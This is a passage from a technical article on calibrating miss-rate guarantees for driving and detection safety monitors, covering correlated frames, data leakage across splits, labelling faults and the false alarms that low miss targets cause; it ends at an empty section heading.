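A camera that records ten frames a second takes fifty nearly identical pictures of one pedestrian in five seconds. A system that misses the pedestrian in one frame will probably miss them in the next, so fifty frames provide little more information about its miss rate than a few would. Driving datasets contain a lot of this repetition. For example, the roughly 40,000 annotated frames in nuScenes come from only 1,000 scenes.

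Correlation between frames makes a measured miss rate less certain than it would be if the frames were independent. When frames from one scene are in both the calibration set and the test set, correlation also makes the measured miss rate lower than it would be on new scenes. A team can remove this bias by putting all frames from a scene in the same set, but the uncertainty remains.

### A collision monitor tested on unseen scenarios

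Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026) kept whole scenarios apart when they tested a collision monitor in the driving simulator CARLA (*Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*). The monitor checks a planned path before the car follows it. It draws the path onto the front camera's image and passes the result to a vision-language model, a neural network that takes images and text. A path counted as unsafe if following it for 2.5 seconds led to a collision.

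The data were 40,455 frames from 90 simulated runs of 30 scenarios, which involved hard braking, walls, or pedestrians on the road. The split kept all runs of a scenario together. The test set had 15,321 frames, of which 2,489 were unsafe. The target miss rate was 10%.

When the researchers asked the models Qwen and Cosmos whether a path was safe, Qwen flagged 4.6% of the unsafe frames and Cosmos flagged 39.1%. The researchers therefore trained a small classifier on each model's internal activations and used its output as the danger score. With ordinary class-conditional calibration, the monitor caught 77.5% of unsafe frames with Qwen and 80.5% with Cosmos, missing about twice as many as the target allows. Its false alarm rates were 27.7% with Qwen and 30.4% with Cosmos.

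Their own method adapts the threshold to the scene. It gives more weight to calibration frames that resemble the current one, then adds a conformal correction computed from a separate set of frames. This version caught 89.6% and 88.4% of unsafe frames, with false alarm rates of 51.8% and 44.5%.

The theorem doesn't explain the improvement, because both versions have the same guarantee. Both also need exchangeability, which Marques and colleagues concede their correlated frames violate. Part of the improvement may come from sounding more alarms. The study doesn't report how many false alarms the ordinary version would give with its threshold low enough to catch 89% of unsafe frames, so we can't tell how much the adaptation contributed. And because the study is a simulation with three staged kinds of hazard, it provides little evidence about miss rates on real roads.

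### How many independent frames a scene is worth

Marques and colleagues report that both results of their method lie within a 90% confidence interval around the target. They calculated the interval from the beta-binomial distribution described in the previous section, which a different Marques derived. With 856 unsafe frames for the correction and 2,489 for the test, the interval runs from about 88% to 92%, so the Cosmos result is only just inside it. But this calculation treats every frame as an independent event.

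Statisticians measure the effect of correlation on such an interval with a quantity called the design effect. Suppose a test set has G scenes with m dangerous frames each, and the system's miss rate is p. Let ρ be the correlation between missing one frame and missing another frame of the same scene. Each frame's outcome has variance p(1 − p), and each pair of frames from one scene has covariance ρp(1 − p). Adding these up, the variance of the measured miss rate is

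p(1 − p)/(Gm) · [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The factor in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of frames by it gives the number of independent frames that would be equally informative.

Marques and colleagues don't say how many scenarios their test set had, but its share of the frames suggests about 11. If it had 10 scenarios with about 249 unsafe frames each and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect would be 1 + 248 × 0.1, or 25.8, and the 2,489 unsafe frames would carry about as much information as 96 independent ones. A ρ of 0.1 is not extreme. With an average miss rate of 10%, it would arise if the system missed 0.5% of frames in half the scenarios and 19.5% in the other half.

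| ρ | Design effect | Effective number of frames | Standard error of a 10% miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2,489 | 0.6 points |
| 0.01 | 3.5 | about 715 | 1.1 points |
| 0.1 | 25.8 | about 96 | 3.1 points |
| 0.5 | 125 | about 20 | 6.7 points |
| 1 | 249 | 10 | 9.5 points |

More frames from the same scenarios would hardly help. As the number of frames per scenario, m, grows, the effective number of independent frames approaches G/ρ, where G is the number of scenarios and ρ is the correlation between frames in the same scenario. With a ρ of 0.1, ten scenarios can never be equivalent to more than 100 independent frames.

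The calibration frames have the same problem. If the 856 unsafe frames used for the correction came from four scenarios, roughly their share of the data, they would carry as much information as about 38 independent frames at the same ρ. The 90% interval would then run from about 81% to 99%. A result inside an interval that wide is weak evidence that the adaptive method meets its target. It would also be less certain that the ordinary version fails, since its 80.5% with Cosmos would be at the edge of the interval.

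A team can estimate an interval for the miss rate without guessing ρ. It draws scenes at random from its test set, with replacement, keeps all the frames of each scene it draws, and recomputes the miss rate. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 90% of the results is an approximate interval. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, resample whole drives in this way because scenes from one drive are also correlated. To include the uncertainty in the threshold, the team would have to resample the calibration scenes too. With only ten scenes, the interval is rough, and resampling cannot produce a kind of scene that the ten don't include.

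Correlation can also matter little. Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova (2026), in *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance*, calibrated a checker for passport photos on synthetic images, with about 15 images per person. The coverage of faulty photos had a standard deviation of 1.3 to 1.4 percentage points between splits, compared with the 1.0 they expected from independent images. Even this small excess may not come from correlation, because the expected figure ignores chance variation in the calibration set, and including it would raise the figure to about 1.5. The checker has a separate threshold for each photo requirement, and for most requirements the test set had little more than one faulty image per person. This made m in the design effect close to 1, which probably explains why the correlation was harmless. In driving data, m is much larger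 when a single hazard appears in many consecutive frames.

### Scenes on both sides of a split

Suppose a team has ten scenes with 200 dangerous frames each, and all frames in a scene have nearly the same danger score. The team shuffles the 2,000 frames, calibrates on half of them with a 5% target and tests on the other half. Shuffling guarantees that the measured miss rate is 5% on average. But the threshold lies among the scores of the lowest-scoring scene, so the system will miss a new scene that scores below all ten. The probability of this is 1/11, or about 9%.

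A grouped split, which keeps all frames of a scene on the same side, would expose the problem. With five scenes for calibration and five for testing, the measured miss rate would average about 17%. This is higher than 9% because the team would calibrate on only five scenes, but it would correctly show that five are too few for a 5% target.

Near-duplicates can also make the model itself look more accurate than it is, when they are in both its training and its test data. In *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026) trained networks to recognise places in a mine from a phone's magnetic field readings. Each example was a window of 700 readings, so two windows that start one reading apart share 99.86% of their data. Precision was 0.14 higher with a random split than in a test with a new phone, and 0.41 higher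 than in a test with a new person. Near-duplicates explain only part of these gaps, because a new phone or person also makes the task harder.

How the data should be split depends on the claim being tested. According to the guide *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), splitting by record can be appropriate for personalised predictions, but a claim about new people requires keeping each person's records together. A monitor for a bus that always runs the same route could reasonably be tested on that route, but a single route would not be enough to test a monitor for a car sold nationwide.

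Some recordings, such as the racing telemetry in which Kotla found correlated errors for every driver, have no natural scenes to group by. *Neural Conjugate Aggregation* (2026) divides continuous environmental measurements into seven-day blocks and leaves 36 hours between them, long enough for the correlation between the model's errors to fade.

A grouped split prevents leakage, but it doesn't make the individual images exchangeable, as Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova point out. It can also reveal a coverage shortfall without revealing the cause. In *Making Conformal Predictors Robust in Healthcare Settings*, Chatterjee, Razin and colleagues (2026) classified brain recordings and fell well short of their coverage target on new patients in one dataset. But ordinary conformal prediction reached only 53% coverage on that dataset even with a random split, against a target of 80%. A random split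 should not produce so large a shortfall, so the shortfall on new patients may also have another cause.

### What a guarantee can cover

A guarantee comes from calibration, not from grouped splits or resampling, which only test a system. The guarantee's scope depends on what the team counts as one calibration case.

| Calibration cases | What the miss target limits |
|---|---|
| All dangerous frames, pooled | Misses among further frames from the same pool of scenes |
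| One random dangerous frame per scene | Misses of one random dangerous frame from a new scene |
| All dangerous frames, with equal total weight for each scene | Misses of one random dangerous frame from a new scene |
| The highest-scoring frame of each dangerous event | New events that pass without any alarm |
| The lowest-scoring dangerous frame of each drive | New drives with at least one missed frame |

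Except for the pooled method, all of these need exchangeable scenes, events or drives, but none needs independent frames within them.

Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models*, proposed drawing one case per group, and Luo and colleagues did the same with their driving scenes. *Cocoon* (2024), a study of object detection, calibrates on one random frame from each of 100 nuScenes scenes. It cites Luo and colleagues for the view that scenes are distinct enough to be exchangeable. However, distinctness alone does not make scenes exchangeable, because two scenes that look different can come from the same drive or the same rainy afternoon. If the calibration scenes come from a handful of drives, the team should draw one frame per drive.

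Drawing one frame per scene discards most of the data, so the threshold depends heavily on which frames happen to be drawn. Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, keep all the cases and give each group the same total weight. For an alarm calibrated on K scenes, their rule picks the highest threshold for which

(1 + sum over scenes of the share of dangerous frames missed)/(K + 1) ≤ α.

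This is the formula for conformal risk control from the first section, with scenes in place of images. At a 5% target, it requires at least 19 scenes (K ≥ 19), however many frames each scene has. In simulations with 100 groups of five cases, half of them used for calibration, the standard deviation of coverage across trials was about 3.1 percentage points with equal weighting and 5.6 points with one case per group.

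Both methods limit the average miss rate over new scenes, so a few scenes can still have a very high miss rate. *From fleet trajectories to single-cell promises* (2026) shows how much coverage can vary between battery cells in conformal estimates of battery health from real telemetry. On random splits that kept each cell's data together, coverage over all cells was 90.6%, against a target of 90%, but 28% of the cells had coverage below 85%. On the dataset's official split, one cell had coverage of 1.4%.

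No method can rule this out in general. Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2022) prove in *Conformal Prediction Intervals with Temporal Dependence* that, without assumptions about the data, only infinitely wide intervals can guarantee the target coverage over time within almost every individual series. Such intervals are equivalent to an alarm that always sounds.

A team can, however, limit the share of drives in which anything goes wrong. *Episode-Calibrated Action Prefixes from Robot-Object Graph Forecasts* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for a robot that pushes objects. The robot predicts how an object will move and commits to up to eight steps before it looks again, as long as the predicted error stays within a tolerance. If each of ten independent decisions in an episode is safe with probability 90%, the chance of at least one failure is about 65%, so Li and colleagues calibrated on the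 largest error in each episode.

In replays of simulated pushes with a 10% target, the error exceeded the tolerance in 29 of 60 test episodes after calibration on 877 pooled decisions, but in only four after calibration on 60 whole episodes. With whole-episode calibration, the robot committed to an average of 4.0 steps instead of 6.9. On recordings of real pushes with a tolerance of 2 millimetres, failed episodes fell from 22 to five, but at 1 millimetre the calibrated robot never committed to any steps. *ENCP* (2026) uses the same method for robots that navigate by spoken or written instructions.

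A driver doesn't need an alarm in every dangerous frame. One alarm per event is enough if it comes in time, so calibrating on the highest score in each event is probably the best choice for a warning system. Only frames early enough for the driver to react should count. CARLA's unsafe frames would then be grouped into perhaps a few dozen events, making the true sample size clear from the start.

### Shared streets

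Even a split that keeps scenes whole can put the same street in both the training and evaluation sets. Lilja, Fu and colleagues (2023) measured this overlap in two widely used driving datasets in *Localization Is All You Evaluate*. In the standard nuScenes split, 79.4% of validation frames and 85.5% of test frames lie within 5 metres of a training frame. In Argoverse 2, the figures are 45.0% and 41.9%.

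Lilja and colleagues studied networks that draw a map of the road from camera images. When they trained and tested the best camera-based network on separate parts of the same cities, its accuracy score fell from 72.7 to 26.2 on nuScenes and from 65.3 to 55.2 on Argoverse 2. With the standard split, another network correctly drew road edges that no camera could see, which suggests that it had memorised the streets.

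The effect extends to planning. In NAVSIM, another driving benchmark, Poh and colleagues found that 89.6% of test scenes were within 4 metres of a training scene. They trained planners on either the standard split or a geographically separate one, and compared them on 7,941 scenes that neither group had seen. One planner scored zero in 5.4% of these scenes when trained on the standard split and in 10.6% when trained on the separate one. With the separate split, its average score was 6.9 points lower at places that the standard training drives had passed, but only 0.7 points lower elsewhere.

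Löwens and colleagues had earlier concluded that memorised locations were unlikely to explain such scores. They removed Pittsburgh from a planner's training data and saw no drop, but some of their test scenes were computer-generated views. When Poh and colleagues removed Pittsburgh and tested two other planners on recorded scenes, both lost about 11 points there.

Apparently no one has published a measurement of how this leakage affects a conformal test. In theory, the effect depends on which of the training, calibration and test sets share streets. If the calibration and test scenes both lie on streets from the training data, the measured miss rate cannot reveal the leakage, just as it cannot when a model has trained on the whole pool. But in a new neighbourhood, dangerous events would score lower, and the old threshold would miss too many of them.

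This could apply to the nuScenes experiments of Luo and colleagues, though probably less than to camera-based systems, because their model predicts the movements of other vehicles, and memorising a street helps less with that. A team can check by calibrating on streets in the training data and then counting misses on streets outside it. If the miss rate exceeds the target, the team should recalibrate on streets outside the training data, then test the new threshold on other streets not used for training or calibration.

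## Whether recorded labels capture the dangerous events

A miss bound covers the events that someone labelled dangerous, whether or not they really were. The proof doesn't depend on what the labels mean, so if a team labelled driving scenes by tossing a coin, the bound would still hold for the scenes labelled "dangerous". Testing on independent events or unseen streets doesn't solve this problem, because the test uses the same kind of label as the calibration.

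### Closeness as a stand-in for danger

A 5% bound on missed crashes requires recordings of at least 19 crashes, and nuScenes is far too small to supply them. Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) selected the 1,000 scenes in *nuScenes* from 15 hours and 242 kilometres of driving. Fong, Liong and colleagues (2025) report in *nuScenes Revisited* that expert drivers were at the wheel. Caesar and colleagues deliberately included jaywalkers and other potentially dangerous situations. These are not crashes, but they show that *A Framework for Generating Dangerous Scenes for Testing Robustness* overstates its case when it says that datasets of this kind are "designed to be faultless" and contain no difficult manoeuvres.

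Luo and colleagues use closeness instead. In their weighted distance, the value for a car straight ahead is the number of seconds one's own car would need to reach it. They counted a situation as unsafe when this distance was below 25 on nuScenes or below 3.5 on Lyft. At the average nuScenes speed of 16 kilometres per hour, a cut-off of 25 includes a car 110 metres ahead or almost 25 metres to the side. At the same speed, a cut-off of 3.5 includes only cars within about 16 metres ahead or 3.5 metres to the side, roughly the next lane.

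The number of unsafe examples fits such a loose definition. The counts given earlier imply that about half to two-thirds of the sampled nuScenes situations were labeled "unsafe". A system that caught 95% of them would warn in 45% to 63% of all the sampled situations, and all those warnings would be correct according to the labels. The false alarm rate of under 1% on nuScenes therefore doesn't mean that warnings were rare.

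The cut-off also determines which events the bound covers. With a cut-off of 25 and a 5% target, the system fails to warn in at most 5% of cases where another car comes within a weighted distance of 25. Those cases include near-collisions, but the bound does not apply to near-collisions separately. If they make up a share s of the unsafe events, a system with a target of α can miss up to α/s of them. On Lyft, about 2% of situations fell below a weighted distance of 3.5. If the share were the same on nuScenes, those situations would make up 3% to 4% of its unsafe events, and a system could miss all of them and still meet a 5% target.

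A real system would probably do better, because the predicted distance tends to be smallest when the true distance is smallest. The exceptions occur when a car suddenly does something the predictor did not forecast, and these can be the most dangerous events. A team that wants a bound on near-collisions has to calibrate on near-collisions, which takes many more recordings. At the Lyft rate, all 952 nuScenes scenes would contain about 20 events below 3.5, barely enough to calibrate for a 5% target, leaving none for training or testing.

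Researchers can record actual failures when those failures do little damage. In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) predict whether a simulated racing car and small physical cars will stay on the track. Leaving the track is a real failure in these tests. It is a weaker sign of failure on a full-size circuit, where Kotla counted track-limit violations as incidents, and neither setting resembles a public road.

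### Events that the warning prevents

Luo and colleagues define danger by what would happen without a warning. Once the system is in use, drivers react to its warnings, so the log no longer shows what would have happened without them.

Suppose drivers meet 100 dangerous situations and the system warns of 95. The drivers avert 80 of those 95, so the log shows 20 bad outcomes, 15 with a warning and 5 without. If only bad outcomes count as dangerous events, the system appears to have missed 5 of 20, or 25%, although its true miss rate is 5%. The warnings for the 80 averted events look like false alarms, even though they were correct.

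In general, if the true miss rate is m and drivers avert a share a of the events they are warned about, the apparent miss rate is

m / (m + (1 − m)(1 − a)).

If the system misses 5% of dangerous events (m = 5%), the miss rate computed from recorded labels rises as drivers avert more of the events they were warned about. It is 9.5% if they avert half of those events and 100% if they avert all of them.

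A team that recalibrates on the 20 bad outcomes will set the threshold too low. At a 5% target, k is 1, so the new threshold is the lowest of the 20 scores, which belongs to one of the five missed events. The system would have caught all 100 situations at that threshold. Its expected miss rate is about 1%, but it will give more false alarms than a 5% target requires. A team that looks at the apparent false alarms instead may raise the threshold and cause more misses.

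Unrecorded misses have the opposite effect, as the discussion of online updating showed. If the log contains only a share q of the misses, the apparent rate is correct only when q equals 1 − a, that is, when misses and catches are equally likely to be logged, and a team has no reason to expect that. Drivers also avert some kinds of event more easily than others, such as those with a longer warning time, so the mix of logged events differs from the mix the system will meet.

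One remedy is to run the system silently and record when it would have warned, so that the outcome shows what happens without a warning. The nuScenes and Lyft experiments work the same way, because Luo and colleagues computed the warnings from finished recordings. For a new fleet, the main objection is ethical, since the company would withhold warnings that it has reason to think could prevent crashes. It could limit the harm by silencing the system on a random tenth of drives, but it would then need about 190 dangerous events across the fleet to get 19 usable ones.

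Silent operation also doesn't remove the driver's own reactions. Luo and colleagues' formal definition concerns what would happen without a warning, but their abstract refers to what would happen without "corrective action". If a driver notices a braking lorry and stops in time unaided, the event is safe by the formal definition but dangerous by the abstract's. A silent system's log can only be used to label events by the formal definition, and those labels depend on how attentive the drivers were. An expert driver in a test car will have fewer bad outcomes than a tired commuter on the same road.

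The other remedy is counterfactual simulation. The team takes a recording up to the moment of the warning, replaces what the driver did next with a model of an unwarned driver, and checks whether a collision follows. The label then depends on that model. If the simulated driver never reacts, many ordinary approaches to a red light end in a collision and the team labels far too many events dangerous, whereas a driver who always brakes at the last moment produces too few. Other road users are also hard to simulate because they react to the car. A cyclist, for example, might have swerved if the car had kept going.

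The results look better than they should if the same prediction model is used for both the danger score and the simulation that determines the label. When that model fails to predict that a car will turn across the road, the score is low and the simulation shows no collision, so the event is labeled safe and the miss is not counted. The simulation should therefore use a different model, and the team should check the simulation on drives without warnings, where the real outcome is known.

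### Objects the detector never finds

For cameras, a guarantee may leave out the most serious kind of miss, an object the detector fails to find. Timans and colleagues state that their guarantee does not cover undetected objects. They tested their 90% margins on COCO and two sets of road images, BDD100K and Cityscapes. The guarantee applies separately to people, cars and other classes. They also calibrate a set of possible class labels for each object, so the guarantee still holds if the detector mistakes a bus for a lorry.

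An object counts as detected only if a predicted box overlaps its true box enough. The usual measure is intersection over union, the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and Timans and colleagues require at least 0.5. Suppose a detector finds 80 of 100 pedestrians by this standard. The 90% guarantee applies only to those 80, so the margins contain about 72 of them. The other 28 or so pedestrians are either partly outside the margins or missed, yet the reported coverage is 90%.

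Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control*, show how much this choice matters. They labelled signals in 3,414 images from videos of French railway lines, kept every box with a confidence of at least 0.3, and calibrated only the margins, with a 10% target. When they counted only detected signals, a YOLOv5m detector they had trained further on railway images needed the smallest margins, which enlarged its boxes by about a third in width and height. They note that its margins were small partly because it drew few boxes, and drew them accurately.

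They then counted every labelled signal that was not fully inside the enlarged boxes, and the same detector became the worst. Its boxes had to be about 13 times as wide and high to meet the target. A box that large can contain a signal the detector never found, just because the signal is nearby. This counts as a success under the guarantee, but it would hardly help a train driver. Two detectors without the extra training could not meet the target with any margin, because they had drawn no boxes on too many of the images with signals.

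Lowering the confidence threshold gives more boxes, so it is better to calibrate the threshold too. In *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025) first choose a threshold that keeps enough boxes, then choose the margins and the sets of class labels. This is difficult because the margins depend on a threshold computed from the same calibration images, which breaks the symmetry between those images and the new one.

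They solve this by computing two thresholds, one assuming the worst possible loss on the new image and the other assuming no loss. The threshold they would choose if they could also see the new image must lie between the two. They calibrate the margins with the less cautious threshold, which keeps fewer boxes, and use the more cautious one on new images. The margins are then large enough if extra boxes never increase the loss. In practice, an extra box can increase the loss by changing which predicted box the procedure pairs with which object, so they replace the loss with an upper bound that cannot rise as boxes are added.

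The loss for the confidence threshold compares only the numbers of boxes. If an image contains five pedestrians and the detector keeps four boxes, the strict version gives a loss of 1 and the milder version 0.2. If it keeps five boxes, both versions give a loss of zero, even if all five are around parked cars. The second step checks position by measuring how much of each labelled object lies inside its enlarged box. But several objects can share one box, so a large box around a group may count as covering everyone in it. The guarantee therefore limits how much the boxes leave uncovered, but it doesn't limit how many people the detector fails to pick out individually.

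Andéol and Mossina's team calibrated the method on 2,500 COCO images and tested it on another 2,500. The measured losses were below or very close to their targets. The detectors kept an average of 10 to 26 boxes per image, depending on the detector, the target and the version of the loss. The method does not bound false detections.

Even this method can only choose among boxes that the detector proposes, so no threshold can recover an object that has no box. If the detector proposes no matching box for an average share u of the objects in each image, the method cannot meet a miss target of u or less. For this reason, it could not meet a 10% target with the detector in the weather study.

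Detection software sometimes deletes the box of an object that the network has found. To remove duplicates, it usually deletes the box with the lower confidence score when two boxes overlap strongly, which can also delete the box of a pedestrian standing partly behind another. A designer can change that step, but if the network itself fails to detect the object, only a better detector or another sensor will help. In the railway study, further training on about 1,400 images made the 10% target reachable for both detectors that had failed without it.

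### Selecting and labelling events

The way a team selects and labels its events can push the threshold in either direction.

| Fault in the calibration events | Threshold | Miss rate in use | False alarms in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too many obvious dangers | Too high | Above target | Fewer |
| Too many difficult cases | Too low | Below target | More |
| No labels for dangers that are hard to see | Too high | Above target | Fewer |
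| Safe cases labelled dangerous | Too low | Below target | More |

A test on other events from the same collection would not reveal these faults, because those events have them too. The measured miss rate would still meet the target in every row.

Staged events tend to be obvious, since a dummy crossing an empty test track in daylight is easier to recognise than a child between parked cars. Events picked by hand can be biased towards easy or hard cases. Caesar and colleagues chose "interesting" scenes for nuScenes, including both striking dangers and situations that could be difficult for an automated vehicle, so the net bias is unclear. The bias is clearer in nuImages, a related set of 93,000 images. Fong and colleagues chose about three-quarters of them mainly because a detector was uncertain about them, and sampled the rest at random. A threshold calibrated on the whole set would probably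 be too low for ordinary traffic. Calibrating on the random quarter alone would avoid this bias.

Using a detector to find the events is riskier if it overlooks the same things as the system under test. In the railway study, the researchers ran a detector over the videos to find frames worth labelling, then labelled every visible signal in those frames by hand. If the detector overlooked a signal and found nothing else in the frame, that signal was unlikely to be in the dataset. Miss rates measured on these images are therefore probably too low, even though the researchers set the detector to accept doubtful cases.

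*WaymoQA* (2025), a dataset of questions about driving scenes, avoids this dependence. It draws on a list of 47 pre-crash situations from the American road safety agency NHTSA to find safety-critical scenes, and human annotators made the final choice. The list makes the selection easier to repeat but may leave out dangers that fit none of the 47 types.

Missing labels do the most harm when people and detectors miss the same events. Suppose that 10 of 100 dangerous events have no label because the pedestrian was barely visible, and that the system misses all 10. After calibration on events like the other 90, it misses about 5% of those, so the measured miss rate is about 5% but the true rate is about 14.5%. If the missing labels were unrelated to the scores, the threshold would still be correct on average, though the team would have fewer events for calibration. The system would also detect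 most of the unlabelled dangers, and the team would count those detections as false alarms.

In nuScenes, annotators labelled an object only if at least one lidar or radar point fell on it. (Lidar measures distance with laser light.) Fong and colleagues explain that objects without such points are probably hidden or far away, but a hidden pedestrian can step into the road a second later. When they checked the labels by watching videos with the boxes drawn in, they also found several missing, even though the annotators were experts.

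The same rule labels some objects that no camera can see. Fong and colleagues consider this unfair to camera-only detectors, which is a good objection when the aim is to rank detectors. A safety bound should keep these labels, because the hidden objects are real and a car with only cameras will miss them.

False labels of danger mainly cause false alarms. Suppose 10 of 100 "dangerous" calibration events are ordinary safe cases, and they have the 10 lowest scores. With a 5% target, the threshold is the fifth-lowest score, near the middle of the scores for safe cases. The system catches nearly every real danger but also sounds an alarm in more than half of all safe cases. Andéol and Mossina's team warn of a similar effect in object detection. COCO annotators sometimes drew one extra box around a whole group of objects. When a label is wrong and the detector is right, the correction needed to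 satisfy the label can be arbitrarily large.

Some events have no clear label. The survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) discusses traffic videos for which researchers decided whether there was a collision by rounding the annotators' average score. The survey takes this as a sign that the annotators disagreed about some videos. With five annotators, for example, rounding treats a three-to-two vote the same as a unanimous one, and the bound doesn't cover an event that only two of them consider dangerous. A more cautious team could label an event dangerous if any annotator does. The bound would then cover the disputed events, but the system probably gives these lower scores, so the threshold would be lower and there would be more false alarms.

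## What a low miss rate costs in false alarms

Setting a lower target miss rate usually causes more false alarms, and the guarantee on misses doesn't limit how many. Luo and colleagues say these false alarms may occur because safe and dangerous cases get similar scores or because the calibration set contains too few dangerous examples.

### Overlapping scores and small calibration sets

Even with unlimited data, no threshold can separate cases that have the same score. Only a better score can reduce the overlap between safe and dangerous cases. Suppose the danger scores for safe and dangerous cases follow bell curves of equal width, with means three standard deviations apart. The separation is good, and a random dangerous case outscores a random safe one 98% of the time. With a miss target of 10%, the system gives false alarms in 4.3% of safe cases. That rate rises to 8.8% at a 5% target,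 25% at 1% and 54% at 0.1%. It rises quickly because lowering the miss target moves the threshold from the thin upper tail of the safe scores towards their peak.

When dangerous examples are scarce, false alarms are unavoidable even if the scores separate perfectly. Luo and colleagues consider rules that use only the order of the scores. They prove that if such a rule has T dangerous examples and guarantees a miss rate of at most ε, then

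false alarm rate ≥ 1 − (1 + T)ε.

With ten examples and a 5% target, the false alarm rate is at least 1 − 11 × 0.05, or 45%. This minimum falls to 20% with 15 examples and to zero with 19, the same number the threshold rule needs.

The proof uses the ranking argument, by which a new dangerous event is equally likely to take any of the T + 1 positions among the calibration scores. If the system stays silent with probability s in one of these positions, it misses at least a share s/(T + 1) of dangerous events. Keeping the miss rate at or below ε therefore requires s ≤ (1 + T)ε. Every safe case also lands in one of these positions, so the system stays silent on safe cases with probability at most (1 + T)ε and gives a false alarm with probability at least 1 − (1 + T)ε.

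With ten examples, a system can reach the 45% minimum only by randomizing. It sounds the alarm at random 45% of the time, regardless of the score, and otherwise uses the lowest calibration score as its threshold. It then misses 0.55/11, or 5%, of dangerous events. The simpler rule from the first section doesn't randomize, so with ten examples it sounds the alarm every time.

Luo and colleagues suspect that the same minimum applies to every rule, including those that use the actual values of the scores. With only ten dangerous examples, we cannot rule out that one dangerous event in 11 looks just like ordinary safe driving. Suppose the scores of the ten examples and the new event come from shuffling ten dangerous scores and one safe score. The shuffled sequence is exchangeable, so a guarantee for all exchangeable data must hold for it too. In one shuffle out of 11, the safe score lands in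 the place of the new event. If the system stayed silent on more than 55% of such scores, it would miss more than 5% of the events.

A small calibration set raises the false alarm rate even when it meets the minimum size. In the bell-curve example with a 5% target miss rate, the false alarm rate averages about 15% with 19 dangerous events, compared with 8.8% with unlimited data. With 19 events, the threshold is the lowest of their scores, and in some calibration sets that score is very low.

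### Robot grasps and fire images

Luo and colleagues' gripper experiment shows the effect of overlap. Their safety score was a neural network's estimate of the probability that a grasp of a synthetic object would succeed. Relaxing the miss target from 5% to 10% cut false alarms from 11% to 4% of successful grasps. When the researchers mixed random numbers into the score, the miss bound still held, but the false alarm rate rose with the share of noise and reached 90% to 95% when the score was all noise.

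Sandireddy's November 2026 study of fire and smoke alarms has the most detailed figures for real images. It uses the 4,306 test images of D-Fire, a public collection. Some show fire, smoke or both. The rest show neither, but many of these contain things that look like fire or smoke. Its two detectors, YOLOv8n and YOLOv5s, draw boxes around suspected fire or smoke and give each box a confidence score.

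Sandireddy compared three ways of turning the boxes into one danger score per image. The first uses the highest confidence of any box. The second combines the three most confident boxes as if they were independent evidence, so several weak boxes can add up to an alarm. The third uses the highest confidence but ignores boxes that cover less than 0.1% of the image. The table shows the false alarm rates averaged over the 200 random splits, with YOLOv8n first and YOLOv5s second.

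| Danger score | 10% miss target | 5% miss target | 1% miss target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest confidence | 1.3% / 0.8% | 2.3% / 1.4% | 9.2% / 6.9% |
| Three boxes combined | 1.0% / 0.5% | 1.9% / 1.2% | 8.4% / 6.7% |
| Small boxes ignored | 1.5% / 0.8% | 3.0% / 1.9% | 19.1% / 21.9% |

All these combinations met their miss targets on average, but the false alarm rate rose from 1.2–3.0% at the 5% target to 6.7–21.9% at the 1% target. For YOLOv8n with the highest-confidence score, lowering the target from 10% to 5% caught 5.0 more of every 100 dangerous images and added 1.0 false alarm per 100 safe ones. Lowering it from 5% to 1% caught only 3.9 more and added 6.9 false alarms, almost nine times as many for each extra dangerous image caught.

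The strict target raises the false alarm rate because a few very difficult images determine the threshold. Some show only a distant fire or a thin plume of smoke. When Sandireddy ignored small boxes, this removed what little evidence there was in these images, and the threshold had to drop almost to zero. At the 1% target, this doubled one detector's false alarm rate and tripled the other's.

Doubtful labels may account for some of the false alarms. In one missed image, the annotators had labelled a white plume from a power station's cooling towers as smoke. In some apparent false alarms from hillside cameras, the detectors had marked a small spot near the horizon, and Sandireddy could not tell whether it was unlabelled distant smoke.

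Calibration can also reduce false alarms. With a common fixed confidence threshold of 0.25, YOLOv5s missed 2.3% of the dangerous images and gave false alarms on 2.9% of the safe ones. If a user can accept a 5% miss rate, the calibrated threshold lowers the false alarm rate to 1.4%.

However, early warning would mean more false alarms than the table shows. At the 5% target, both detectors caught only about 91% to 92% of the smoke-only images, and catching 95% of them would require a lower threshold.

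### From rates to alarms per hour

Even a false alarm rate of 1% or 2% produces many false alarms when a system makes many decisions. A fire camera that checks one image a minute checks 1,440 a day, so false alarm rates of 1.2% to 3.0% would mean 17 to 43 false alarms a day, and 6.7% would mean 96. A camera that faces an ordinary hillside might have fewer, because D-Fire contains many misleading images.

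The same arithmetic applies to a warning system in a car. Suppose it makes one decision per 20-second window and gives a false alarm in 1% of safe windows. An hour has 180 windows, so the driver gets about 1.8 false alarms an hour. If a dangerous event occurs once every 100 hours and the system catches 95% of such events, 100 hours of driving produce about 180 false alarms and 0.95 correct ones, so about one alarm in 190 is correct. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate could be no higher than about one in 19,000 safe windows.

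The nuScenes experiment is far too small to test for such a rate. Luo and colleagues report a false alarm rate well below 1%, but their shuffled calibration and test data came from 255 scenes. Their counts of unsafe examples imply that only about 85 to 135 of these scenes supplied a safe situation. A system that raised no false alarms in 100 independent safe situations could still have a true false alarm rate of up to 3%, at 95% confidence. In the example above, a 3% rate would mean more than five false alarms an hour.

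False alarms can also lead to harm that the miss bound doesn't count, because a warning helps only if the driver acts on it. If the system misses a share m of dangerous events and the driver ignores a share g of the correct warnings, then the share of dangerous events without an effective warning is

m + (1 − m)g.

If a warning system misses 5% of dangerous situations and the driver ignores 20% of warnings, the driver goes unwarned or ignores the warning in 24% of those situations. Lowering the miss rate to 1% would help only if the driver still ignored less than about 23% of warnings despite the extra false alarms.

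### Counting false alarms as events

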